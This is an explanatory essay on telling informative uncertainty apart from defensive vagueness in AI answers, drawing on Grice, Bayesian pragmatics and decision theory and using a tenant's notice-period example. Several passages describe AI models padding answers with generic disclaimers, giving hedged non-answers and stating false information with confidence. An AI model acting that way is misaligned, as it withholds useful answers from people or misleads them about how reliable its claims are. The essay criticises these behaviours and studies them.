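# Telling informative uncertainty apart from defensive vagueness in AI answers

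## What a hedge is and four proposed tests of a useful one

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or marks it as doubtful, such as "probably", "I think" or "I am not sure". People hedge often, and so do large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude). A hedge is informative if a reader can learn from it how likely the answer is to be wrong, or which part of it may be wrong. Defensive vagueness is hedging or imprecision that lowers the speaker's exposure to blame and tells the reader little or nothing. It can look much like an informative hedge. The term describes what the words do, so a language model can produce defensive vagueness without any motive.

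Take an invented example. A tenant who wants to move out asks an AI system how much notice to give the landlord. Suppose the law where the tenant lives changed a few years ago, so that older contracts require one month's notice and newer ones require two. The tenant does not mention the date of the contract. Here are three answers the system might give:

- "You must give one month's notice."
- "You must give one month's notice. This may vary, please consult a professional."
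- "Probably one month, but the period depends on when you signed the contract, so look at the date on it."

The first answer has no hedge. The second uses the wording of one ("may vary"), but its added sentence is a disclaimer, a general warning about the speaker or the topic that is not tied to a particular claim. The same sentence would fit an answer about a tax return or a sore knee. The last answer gives a source of doubt, which is a stated reason why the answer may be wrong. Here the reason is a detail missing from the question, which the tenant can easily look up. For other questions, it might be conflicting evidence or outdated knowledge.

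If the contract is a newer one, "one month" is wrong and the plain answer is a miss, meaning a wrong answer without a hedge. If the contract is an old one, "one month" is right and both hedged answers are false alarms, meaning right answers with a hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses nearly the same terms, "missed error" and "false alarm".

False alarms are not necessarily mistakes, because even a perfectly calibrated system produces them. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers turn out right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the usual definition: if a model puts its confidence at 0.45, then about 45 out of 100 such answers should be correct. If "probably" stands for 70%, a perfectly calibrated system will be right seven times out of ten when it says "probably", and all seven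 of those answers count as false alarms. The system could avoid them only by never hedging, or by knowing exactly which of its answers are wrong (in which case it should not give those answers). False alarms should therefore be weighed against misses, and a few of them don't prove that a system hedges badly.

### The tests and the evidence each would need

What would make a hedge useful? Four proposals:

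1. It tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong.
2. It names the source of the doubt.
3. It changes what the reader should do.
4. It is absent when the model is confident.

No standard text seems to present these four proposed tests as a set. They come from research on how people and models express uncertainty, software design guidance, and documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. Nobody designed them to fit together, and a hedge can pass one and fail another. The general case for them rests on Grice's account of what cooperative speakers owe their listeners and on the value of information to someone making a decision.

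**Tracking error.** Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, which offers guidance for AI product designers, recommends words like "will" or "is" where a system performs well and "may", "might" or "probably" where it may make mistakes. Checking whether a system's hedges match its mistakes requires a large number of answers and someone who knows which were right.

In an invented example, two systems each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The first system hedges 15 of its wrong answers and 8 of its right ones. Its hedged answers are wrong 65% of the time (15 of 23) and its unhedged answers about 6% of the time (5 of 77), so a reader learns a lot from seeing a hedge. The second system hedges every answer. It therefore hedges all its wrong answers, but its hedged answers are wrong 20% of the time, which a reader who knew the system's overall record would already expect. A hedged answer from the first system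 could still have the same wording as one from the second.

The second system may even be perfectly calibrated. If its "probably" means 80%, it says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time. This is a problem for a simple reading of the Microsoft advice, in which a designer measures how good the system is overall and picks a suitably cautious word. Such calibration helps a reader decide whether to use the system at all, but not which answers to doubt. To pass the first test, hedges must vary with each answer's risk of error.

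The same is true of human speakers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that decision-makers cannot interpret an expert's confidence unless the expert states it explicitly and someone compares it with experience. For language models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compares hedged and unhedged answers, partly on questions that, like the tenant's, lack a needed detail.

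Deciding which answers contain a hedge also takes more than a search for hedging words. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* that "I think" often marks doubt, but might not when someone has just asked what you think. In the tenant's case, the "may" in "you may leave after one month" grants permission and expresses no doubt.

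**Naming the source** of the uncertainty is the one test that a reader can apply, at least in part, to a single answer. Ulmer and colleagues ask for models that express their uncertainty accurately and explain the reasons for it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists causes of uncertainty including limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, and ambiguity about what the user wants. It also suggests wording, such as "If my information is up to date", for cases where the cause may matter to the user.

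It is easy to see whether an answer names a source of doubt, but checking that it is the right source takes facts from outside the answer. The tenant's third answer, for example, is useful only if the date of the contract does decide the notice period. A system could also attach "if my information is up to date" to every answer, and the phrase would then work as a disclaimer even though it names a source of doubt.

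Naming a correct source of doubt is also not enough if the reply gives no answer. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. OpenAI marks one reply as a violation. It begins "Well, I'm not really sure, and it's hard to say" and then gives a sensible reason for doubt, that the company never officially stated its reason. The preferred reply gives the reasons suggested in reports, adds another possible motive, and then says that neither company has confirmed anything officially.

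**Changing what the reader should do.** The Model Spec's rule of thumb is that the model should communicate uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and that doing so matters more when the uncertainty is greater or a wrong answer would do more harm. The current wording may differ, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two revisions since the edition quoted here, one in December 2025 and one in August 2026, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

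The evidence for this test has to include the reader's stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that "one month" is wrong. A tenant who is moving in with family, and could easily stay on for a few more weeks, can reasonably act on the answer. A tenant who has already signed for a new flat, and would have to pay two rents if the answer were wrong, should check it. The same hedge leads to different decisions because the two tenants have different checking thresholds, the probability of error above which a reader does better to verify an answer than to act on it.

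The time and money needed for a check also matter. "Consult a professional" may mean a fee and a week's wait, so many tenants would sensibly skip it. "Look at the date" takes a minute, so even a tenant with little to lose might as well do it. A hedge that suggests a quick check can therefore change what the tenant should do at a level of doubt where a bare "probably" would not.

All of this concerns what a reader *should* do. Experiments are needed to find out what readers actually do, which can differ because people vary in their tolerance for risk and, as Ulmer and colleagues note, will act differently on the same hedged response.

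**Absence when confident.** A needless hedge may send the tenant off to verify an answer that was fine, and if this happens often enough, the tenant will probably stop noticing hedges. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists among the things to avoid a "wishy-washy response out of caution when it isn't needed", along with excessive disclaimers and useless caveats. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

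In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a string of characters that a standard program computes from a text. This hash appears all over the web, and OpenAI accepts the correct string without a hedge. It rates the same string as having minor issues when "If I remember correctly" comes before it. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model has not memorised, OpenAI accepts a reply that says the model isn't sure and recommends running a dedicated tool.

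Applying this test requires a measure of the model's confidence other than its wording. Researchers usually get one by asking the same question many times and checking how consistently the same claim comes back. This measure doesn't depend on whether the claim is correct, so the fourth test can give a different result from the first. For example, a model whose training data all predates the change in tenancy law may answer "one month" every time, without a hedge. It passes the fourth test because it is confident, but on the first test its answer is a miss for every tenant with a newer contract. Another model may alternate between "one month" and "two months", then give the right one with "probably". That hedge reflects the model's actual uncertainty, but the first test counts it as a false alarm because the answer is correct.

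### Vagueness and hedging

A vague claim is imprecise, while a hedged claim is marked as doubtful, however precise it is. For example, "one or two months" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "probably one month" is precise but expresses some doubt.

Linguists have drawn a similar distinction among hedges. Paige and colleagues describe a 1982 proposal by Prince and others that separates approximators from shields. Approximators, such as "sort of", make the content of a claim less exact, while shields change the speaker's relation to that content. Some shields signal a lack of commitment ("I think"). Others attribute the claim to someone else ("according to her estimates"), which relieves the speaker of responsibility but may also tell the reader whom to ask.

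Design guidance makes this separation too. Microsoft gives advice on words like "may" and "probably", and has a separate pattern for numbers that recommends ranges, rounded figures or "about" when a system may make mistakes. In OpenAI's example, about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is a violation because it implies a precision that nobody has. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners generally take round numbers as approximate, so calling 52 "50" is usually fine, whereas calling 50 "52" can mislead.

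So a vague answer can still be informative. A tenant who is told "one or two months" can give two months' notice and be safe either way. But "you must give reasonable notice" doesn't help a tenant who has to put a date in a letter. Hedges also vary in how much they inform, partly because hedging words are imprecise about how much doubt they express. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of around 42%. A tenant who reads that one month is "possibly" enough learns that there is some doubt, but very little about how much.

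Vagueness needs to be distinguished from hedging mainly because tests that look only at hedges can miss it. A system that told every tenant to give "reasonable notice" would never be wrong, so it would have no misses, and it would never hedge, so it would have no false alarms. It would therefore have a perfect record on the first and fourth tests. The second test would not apply, because the answer expresses no doubt whose source it could name. Only the third would detect the problem, since no tenant could decide anything from the answer. Anyone who counts errors and hedges therefore also has to record how much each answer claimed, for instance by asking for a number of months and marking "reasonable notice" as no answer.

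## What a hedge tells a listener, on Grice's account of conversation

If a friend tells the tenant "probably one month", the tenant will gather that the friend isn't certain, but the literal meaning of the words doesn't quite establish this. Ulmer and colleagues describe an approach in linguistics on which a sentence with a word like "probably" is true whenever the probability of the claim is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. A friend who is certain of the one-month rule also puts its probability above 50%, so "probably one month" would be true coming from that friend too. The literal meaning sets only a minimum for the speaker's confidence, so the tenant must be relying on something else to conclude that the friend isn't certain.

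Listeners infer the upper limit of a speaker's confidence by asking why the speaker didn't say something stronger. The philosopher Grice (1975) gave the classic account of this reasoning in *Logic and Conversation*, where he introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without stating it.

### The maxims and the friend in France

Talk, Grice argues, is usually a joint effort with a purpose that both sides accept. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. Under it he lists maxims in four groups:

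- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

The same expectations apply outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

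Sometimes a speaker can't satisfy all the maxims at once. In Grice's example, A is planning a trip through France with B, and would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour isn't too long. A asks where C lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." A can reason as follows:

1. A needs a town to work out the detour, and B knows it. The answer is less informative than Quantity requires.
2. B shows no sign of refusing to cooperate, as someone would who said "my lips are sealed".
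3. B would have a good excuse if naming a town meant saying something without adequate evidence, because Quality forbids that.
4. So B doesn't know which town C lives in.

B never mentioned not knowing. A has learned it anyway, along with the region, and can now stop pressing B and ask someone else.

"Probably one month" works the same way. The tenant wants to know the notice period, and a flat "one month" would be more informative. It would also be shorter, and so better by the maxim of Manner too. If the friend is cooperating and still chose the weaker claim, the friend probably lacks adequate evidence for the stronger one.

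Grice's reasoning takes the tenant only as far as the friend's confidence, which can be misplaced, just as a model's can.

The inference also weakens when the listener can think of another reason for the weaker claim. Grice mentions "Be polite" as a rule speakers follow alongside his maxims, and some speakers have reasons not to cooperate at all. Listeners seem to allow for this. In an experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the speaker was talking about deafness than about insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A natural explanation is that they suspected the speaker of softening bad news.

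### What happens when every answer carries a hedge

A listener can infer from a hedge that the friend is unsure only if the friend sometimes states things flatly. A friend who always hedges would not have said "one month" even if sure.

A formula makes the point exact. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, use a mathematical version of Grice's idea called the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

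L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

In the formula L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) P(p), P(p) is the probability that the listener gives to p before the speaker says anything, S(u | p) is the probability that the speaker would choose the words u if p were true, and L(p | u) is the probability that the listener should give to p after hearing u. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Let p be "the speaker is unsure", and suppose this is true for half of all answers. If the speaker hedges 90% of the unsure answers and 10% of the others, a listener who hears a hedge should be 90% confident that the speaker is unsure (0.45 out of 0.50). After a plain answer, the listener should be only 10% confident of this. If the speaker hedges everything, S(u | p) is the same whether or not the speaker is unsure, so a hedge leaves the listener at 50% and gives them no information that could improve a decision.

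The fourth test, absence when confident, comes from this formula, which also shows that the test is a little too strict as worded. A speaker who hedges one confident answer in ten still tells the listener a great deal, because the information in a hedge depends on the gap between how often the speaker hedges when unsure and when confident.

Experiments on other kinds of words support the idea that what listeners infer depends on what they believe about the speaker. If someone asks for "the tall glass", listeners normally expect a shorter glass nearby, since otherwise "tall" would be pointless. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which listeners drew the usual inference from the adjectives of a speaker who had no special introduction, but showed no sign of it with a second speaker. The review concludes that listeners withhold the inference when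 they don't believe that the speaker chose the word for a reason. It also reports that people judging under-informative remarks, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", were lenient towards a speaker described as having a strong foreign accent, perhaps because they were less sure that this speaker could easily have produced the better sentence. These studies concern adjectives and "some", so applying them to "probably" is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one.

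When a speaker hedges everything, the hedges mislead readers until they notice the habit. Grice notes that hearers who get more information than they need may assume it was given for a particular reason. A tenant who asks an always-hedging system one question will look for the reason behind "this may vary" and doubt the answer, even though the system might give the same answer every time it was asked. The tenant will learn to skip the phrase only after seeing many answers.

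Adding "I'm certain" to confident answers can itself create doubt. In another of Grice's examples, someone who wants to know whether a thing is true is told that it is, that it is certainly true, and what the evidence is. The listener may start to wonder whether the matter is really settled. And once a system marks its confident answers with "definitely", readers can infer that it is less sure when the word is missing, so plain statements begin to sound doubtful.

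### Why the source of doubt belongs in the answer

A bare "probably" lets the tenant infer that the friend lacks evidence, but not what kind of evidence is missing. The maxims of Quantity and Relation are also relevant here.

If someone says they went into a house yesterday and found a tortoise inside the front door, listeners will be surprised to learn later that it was the speaker's own house. On Grice's account, listeners assume that a speaker who is less specific than they could have expected wasn't in a position to be more specific. To explain when listeners are entitled to expect a detail, he compares information to money, which people often give without knowing what the recipient will do with it. A speaker can't foresee every follow-up question, so they should normally include a detail that would let the hearer answer many of them alone.

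The source of doubt is usually a detail of this kind. A tenant who knows that the period depends on the date of the contract can look up the date, ask the landlord a sensible question, or help a neighbour with a different contract. A tenant who hears only "probably one month" will assume that the friend can't be more specific. If the friend knows that the date matters, the hedge is misleading even though it is true.

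Grice's maxim of Relation limits which sources count. Someone mixing ingredients for a cake, he says, doesn't expect their partner to hand them an oven cloth, though it might be welcome later. "Please consult a professional" is often mistimed in the same way. It would be relevant if the landlord had threatened to sue, but it doesn't bear on whether the period is one month or two.

Grice's maxim of Quality sets another limit, because a speaker with only a general sense of doubt must not make up a reason for it. "I'm not sure, and I can't say why" may then be the most cooperative answer. So the second test, naming the source of the doubt, should apply only when the speaker has a source to name, and a reader who sees one answer usually can't tell whether the speaker had one.

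### "Around 20" and "between 10 and 30"

On Grice's account, a weaker claim signals that the speaker lacks evidence for a stronger one, so vagueness looks like a fallback for speakers who can't be more precise. But Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that a vague word sometimes conveys what the speaker knows better than a precise interval does.

Suppose someone asks how many people came to a party. "Between 10 and 30" is precise, because it rules out 9 and 31 and treats everything inside alike. "Around 20" draws no line. In the model that Égré and colleagues propose, "around n" means that the true number x lies somewhere from n − y to n + y, but the listener doesn't know the width y. The listener therefore considers every possible width:

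P(x = k | x is around n) ∝ P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|)

The new probability of a number k depends on how likely k was beforehand and how likely the interval is to be wide enough to include k. Nearly every interval around 20 contains 19, but only the widest contain 2, so numbers near 20 become more probable.

If the listener starts by treating all numbers from 0 to 2n as equally likely, and all widths from 0 to n as equally likely, the probability of k after hearing "around n" simplifies to (n − |n − k| + 1) / (n + 1)². For "around 20", this gives 21/441 for 20 itself, 16/441 for 15 and 11/441 for 10, so the listener thinks 20 is almost twice as likely as 10. After "between 10 and 30", each of the 21 numbers has probability 1/21.

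The table compares the two phrases. Its middle column gives the same calculation for a listener who assumes that "around" never covers numbers more than 10 away. That assumption may be closer to ordinary usage, because Égré and colleagues cite data in which people gave much narrower intervals than the model allows.

| True number | "Around 20", widths up to 20 | "Around 20", widths up to 10 | "Between 10 and 30" |
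|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 15 (or 25) | 3.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 (or 30) | 2.5% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 (or 35) | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Anywhere from 15 to 25 | 46% | 75% | 52% |

"Around 20" always conveys that nearer numbers are likelier than farther ones, which "between 10 and 30" doesn't. Égré and colleagues prove a version of this for any starting beliefs: "around" raises the odds of a nearer number against a farther one, while "between" doesn't change the odds between two numbers inside the interval. But "around" concentrates the listener's belief near 20 only if the listener expects fairly narrow widths. If the listener allows for widths up to 20, "around 20" puts less probability on the range from 15 to 25 than "between 10 and 30" does.

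A cooperative speaker can have good reason to choose a vague phrase. Égré and colleagues measure how far each message leaves the listener from the speaker's own beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is how much more the speaker expects the true number to surprise the listener than the speaker. In their example, the number can be anything from 0 to 8. The speaker is 64% sure that it is 4, gives 16% each to 3 and 5 and 1% each to 1, 2, 6 and 7, and rules out 0 and 8. "Around 4" leaves a divergence of 0.65, which is better than the 0.89 for "between 1 and 7", even though "around 4" doesn't exclude 0 and 8. "Between 3 and 5" is worse than either because it excludes numbers that the speaker thinks possible, which makes the divergence infinite. "Around" is a good compromise here between Quality, which favours a wider range, and Quantity, which favours a narrower one.

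The comparison leaves out one alternative, though, which is to say "I'm 96% sure it's between 3 and 5". If the listener spreads the 96% evenly over those three numbers and the remaining 4% over the other six, the divergence is about 0.24, well below the 0.65 for "around 4". Égré and colleagues object that such statements are complex to articulate and force speakers to be explicit about their state of belief. That objection is fair for someone chatting after a party, but it has less force for a system that can produce an extra clause with no effort, provided the system has a percentage worth stating.

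A listener can also be wrong to hear doubt in a vague word. A teacher who knows that exactly 19 children came to class may say "around 20" just to round off. Égré and colleagues assume in their model that speaker and listener began with the same expectations, which is seldom true. They also mention a theorem by Lipman that a vague language can't work better than a precise one when the speaker is perfectly informed and both sides want the same thing. They aren't sure how it relates to their own result, since they define vagueness differently and their speaker is uncertain.

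How much an approximate answer helps the tenant depends on the question. "Around 800 euros" is a good answer about the likely cost of a removal van, because a small error does little harm. But if the tenant asks about the notice period, "around six weeks" would be a terrible answer, because the law allows only one month or two.

### When the speaker may have no intentions

All of this reasoning assumes that the speaker is cooperating. Grice gives two reasons for that assumption. The first is that people learn to talk this way in childhood and would find it hard to stop. The second is that anyone who wants to give or receive information has an interest in exchanges that follow the maxims, though he says he is not sure he can establish this. Neither reason obviously applies to a language model.

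Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain why a chatbot may lack the intentions that Grice's followers require. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well on a reward model, a program that predicts which responses human raters would prefer. A speaker with a communicative intention is trying to get a particular claim across, whereas a reward model scores wordings and might favour some of them whatever claim they express. The speaker must also intend to affect the listener's mind through the listener recognising that intention, but the reward reflects the averaged preferences of raters who aren't in the conversation. Stone and Stojnić think that retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning only make intentions harder to attribute. Their argument is mostly about what training rewards and leaves open what a trained model represents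 internally, so it makes intentions doubtful without ruling them out. They write only that chatbots "may well lack" them.

They don't conclude that chatbot output is meaningless. A nurse who follows a doctor's written instruction has followed it even if the doctor had another patient in mind, because the words have a meaning of their own. On this view, "probably one month" from a chatbot still means that one month is likelier than not. But that only sets a minimum on how likely it is. Listeners infer that it is less than certain by asking why the speaker held back from a stronger claim, and if nobody held back, that question has no answer. A reader who accepts both halves of the argument can still take one month as likelier than not, but loses most of the doubt that "probably" would convey from a person.

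Readers may draw the inference anyway. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that people apply the maxims to voice assistants. Das and colleagues had 114 people monitor four simulated drones using spoken alerts. One assistant shortened an alert such as "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" when it calculated that the listener could fill in the rest. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones and detected more problems. However, they had to infer only which drone was meant, using a briefing they had just read, and not how sure the assistant was. Das and colleagues also cite a contrary study, in which people read an ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than from an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's ability highly.

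Readers may treat a model as cooperative when it isn't. Ulmer and colleagues compare models that present false information confidently to uncooperative human speakers, except that the models have no intent to deceive. People normally protect themselves by judging whether the source is reliable and the content plausible. With a model, they often lack the background knowledge to judge the content and have no access to any intent. A reader who assumes cooperation will therefore misread plain answers as well as hedged ones, taking a missing "probably" as a sign of good evidence.

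Developers could try to make the assumption true. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds a strong initial case for building conversational agents that follow the maxims, and *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) adds two more, benevolence and transparency, because Grice meant his list for human participants on an equal footing. Checking whether a model complies is difficult. *Not What, But How* (2026) has a judge mark each response as following or breaking each of the four maxims, but under Quality the judge decides whether the response appears "stylistically genuine and reliable", and the marks don't cover factual correctness. A response full of well-placed hedges could therefore pass even if no evidence supported any of them.

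The inference can also be rescued without appealing to intentions. In the Bayesian formula, S(u | p) is how often certain words go with a certain state. People learn what usually follows dark clouds, even though the clouds don't intend to warn anyone. Similarly, a reader who knows how often a system's hedged and plain answers turn out right can use the hedge, whatever produced it. People do seem able to pick up a partner's habits. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), participants took instructions from "Pragmatic Pia" and "Literal Lisa", and when an instruction left something out, they interpreted it according to who had given it.

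A listener can learn this way only if the speaker hedges consistently. Individual people are fairly consistent in the words they use for a given level of confidence, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, but models may not be. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the roles the models played. When answering plainly, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When answering as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. What a reader learns about a model's hedges in one kind of conversation may therefore not hold in another. A tenant who asks about notice periods once every few years will never see enough answers to learn from, and has to rely on someone else's count of how often hedged answers are right.

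## When a hedge is worth something to a decision

Suppose someone did make that count, and published how often a system's hedged and plain answers turn out wrong. A tenant who had never used the system could then look up what its "probably" means. The hedge would still make no difference if the tenant did the same thing after a hedged answer as after a plain one. Decision theory can be used to calculate what a hedge is worth to someone with something at stake.

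### Acting on an answer or checking it

The value of information is how much a signal lowers the expected loss of someone who acts on it in the best way. As a formula:

V = min_a E[loss(a)] − Σ_s P(s) × min_a E[loss(a) | s]

The first term is the average loss of someone who has no signal and picks the action a that loses least on average. The second term is the average loss of someone who sees the signal s and picks the best action for it, with each signal weighted by its probability P(s). A hedge gives only two signals, because an answer either has it or doesn't. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of this difference back at least to Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far they reduced expected loss.

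Now take a reader who can do one of two things with an answer. Acting on it costs nothing if the answer is right and L if it is wrong. Checking it first costs c, and removes the error if there is one. If the probability of error is p, acting loses pL on average, while checking loses c whatever the answer turns out to be. Checking is therefore better when pL is greater than c, which means when

p > c / L

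A reader should check an answer when its probability of error is above c/L, where c is the effort of checking and L is the loss from a mistake, measured in the same units. If c is 3 and L is 10, the threshold is 30%.

Suppose checking an answer takes the reader 3 hours, acting on a wrong answer loses 10 hours, and 20% of the system's answers are wrong. A reader who knows this and gets no hedges faces a 20% risk every time. That is below the 30% threshold for checking, so the reader should act on every answer without checking it. This loses an average of 2 hours per answer (20% of 10), whereas checking would take 3.

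For simplicity, the example assumes that checks are infallible and that the reader cares only about average losses. For people who also care about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists two measures that analysts have used, the gain in expected utility and the most that the person should pay for the information. Raising L, which lowers the threshold, roughly accounts for a reader who dreads the worst outcome.

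### Three hedges compared

Hedge A appears on 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 100 answers, that is 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. So 14 of the 22 hedged answers are wrong (64%), compared with 6 of the 78 unhedged ones (8%). The 30% threshold lies between these figures, so the reader should check hedged answers and act on the rest. The 22 checks take 66 hours, and the 6 missed mistakes lose another 60. That averages 1.26 hours per answer, compared with 2 without the hedge, so the value of hedge A is 0.74 hours per answer.

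Even a perfect hedge, one that appeared on all 20 wrong answers and nowhere else, would not eliminate the loss. The reader would still have to check those 20 answers, because a hedge shows which answers to doubt but doesn't correct them. With those checks, the loss would be 0.60 and the value of the hedge 1.40, so hedge A achieves about half of the maximum value.

Hedge B appears on every answer, so a reader who sees it faces the same 20% risk as before. The reader acts on every answer and loses 2, so the value of hedge B is 0.

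Hedge C appears on 30% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, or 6 wrong answers and 16 right ones. The error rate is 27% with the hedge and 18% without it. Hedge C does track error, since a wrong answer is one and a half times as likely to carry it as a right one. But both error rates are below 30%, so the reader should act either way and still loses 2, and the hedge's value is also 0.

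| | Hedged answers out of 100 | Wrong if hedged | Wrong if plain | Loss per answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0 | – | 20% | 2.00 | – |
| Hedge A | 22 | 64% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Hedge B | 100 | 20% | – | 2.00 | 0 |
| Hedge C | 22 | 27% | 18% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Perfect hedge | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.40 |

Hedges A and C each appear on 22 out of 100 answers, so counting how often each system hedges is not enough to distinguish them.

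An example in Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) shows why hedge C fails this reader. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 when it rains and 2 when it doesn't (she has to carry it around). If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 when it rains and nothing when it doesn't. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 2/5. A forecast helps her only if it moves her across that threshold, so forecasts of 10% and 35% are worth the same to her, because both lead her to leave the umbrella at home.

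So the first test, that a hedge tracks error, isn't enough to show that the hedge is useful. The third test, that the hedge changes what the reader should do, is closest to the formula. If no signal changes the best action, the two parts of the formula are equal and V is zero.

The value of information is never negative for a reader who uses the signal correctly, as the formula assumes, because that reader can always ignore it. A reader who misuses the signal can end up worse off. Someone who checked after every instance of hedge C would make 22 checks and still miss 14 errors, losing 2.06 per answer instead of 2. Someone who took hedge B seriously and checked everything would lose 3 per answer.

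Xu gives a similar example from driving. A truck in the next lane brakes, and the driver behind wants to change lanes. Hidden vehicles cut in 15% of the time overall, but 60% when the truck is braking. A driver who sees the truck brake and still relies on the 15% figure will change lanes and lose out on average, while one who never noticed the truck would have stayed in their lane. Observing something without knowing what it implies can therefore be worse than not observing it. A hedge can likewise leave readers worse off if they don't know how often that system's hedged answers are wrong.

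### What a named source buys

Suppose hedge C stays on the same answers but now includes the source of doubt. Instead of "this may vary", the tenant reads "this depends on when you signed the contract". Checking a hedged answer now takes 1 unit of effort instead of 3, because the tenant knows where to look.

The threshold for checking after a hedge falls to 1/10, or 10%. The error rate after a hedge is still 27%, well above the threshold, so the reader should check. The 22 checks take 22 hours and the 14 wrong answers without a hedge lose 140 hours, a total of 1.62 hours per answer. The value of hedge C rises from 0 to 0.38 hours per answer, although the hedge tracks error no better than before. If the tenant happens to remember the date, the check takes no time and the value is 0.60.

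With 1-hour checks, the loss for hedge A also falls, from 1.26 to 0.82, because the reader saves 2 hours on each of the 22 hedged answers. The second test, naming the source, therefore matters most where a hedge is too weakly related to error to justify a long check, but it also helps where the hedge was already useful.

All this depends on the hedge naming the right source of error. Suppose the date of the contract is the real problem in only half of the wrong answers that carry hedge C, and that checking the date can't reveal any other mistake. The reader still makes 22 quick checks, but they catch 3 errors instead of 6. The loss is then 1.92 and the value only 0.08. If the named source were right for less than about 37% of those wrong answers, the quick check would not be worth making.

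The first test can also favor a hedge that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose hedge B, the one on every answer, named a quick check that removed the error each time. The reader would check all 100 answers, losing 1 per answer to the checking. The hedge would have a value of 1.00, more than the 0.74 for the original hedge A. For the tenant, this would be a system that always says "look at the date on your contract". That would be good advice at least the first time, but once the tenant has learned to look at the date without being told, repeating it adds nothing.

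A system can sometimes do better by asking a question than by hedging. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes a spoken dialogue system that compares the expected benefit of acting on a request with that of clarifying it first. One prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled front-desk tasks at Microsoft. It could ask a general question, such as "You want a shuttle, right?", or one that identified the problem, such as "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did you want a shuttle?" A visitor who hears the second question knows to speak up rather than rephrase the request.

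Paek and Horvitz also use the value of information to choose what the system should find out next. For each thing it could observe, the system works out the best decision under every possible result and weights these by how likely the results are. Examining every sequence of questions would take too much computation, so a common approximation is to consider only the next question. In the tenant's case, the system only needs to ask, "When did you sign the contract?" Answering takes the tenant about as much effort as looking up the date after a hedge, and the system can then give a single, unconditional answer.

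### A confident answer and a costly mistake

The fourth test says that a hedge should be absent when the model is confident. How confident does the model have to be?

Suppose a model is 97% confident that the notice period is one month, and its answers at that confidence are right 97% of the time. For the tenant who has already signed for a new flat, a mistake would cost an extra month's rent, say 1,000 euros. Emailing the landlord would settle the question and take time worth about 10 euros. The tenant's checking threshold, the chance of error above which checking is worthwhile, is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. Acting on the answer without checking loses 30 euros on average (3% of 1,000), while checking loses 10. The tenant should check, and a model told about the tenant's situation should recommend it, even though most people would call 97% confident.

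For the tenant who is moving in with family, a mistake might cost only 100 euros. The checking threshold is then 10%. Acting without checking loses 3 euros on average, so a warning that prompted an email would waste 7 euros. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, so "absent when confident" holds only relative to the stakes. A more accurate test would be that a hedge should be absent when the risk of error is below the reader's checking threshold. OpenAI similarly advises more care when a wrong answer would do more harm.

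The formula values a warning relative to what the reader already knew. A reader who knows that plain answers are wrong 3% of the time, and whose threshold is 1%, would send the email anyway, so the warning is worth nothing to them. But few readers know a system's record, and on Grice's account, people take a plain statement as a sign of good evidence. A tenant who assumes that plain answers are wrong once in a thousand times will act on this one. For that tenant, the warning is worth 20 euros because it corrects a mistaken belief about the system.

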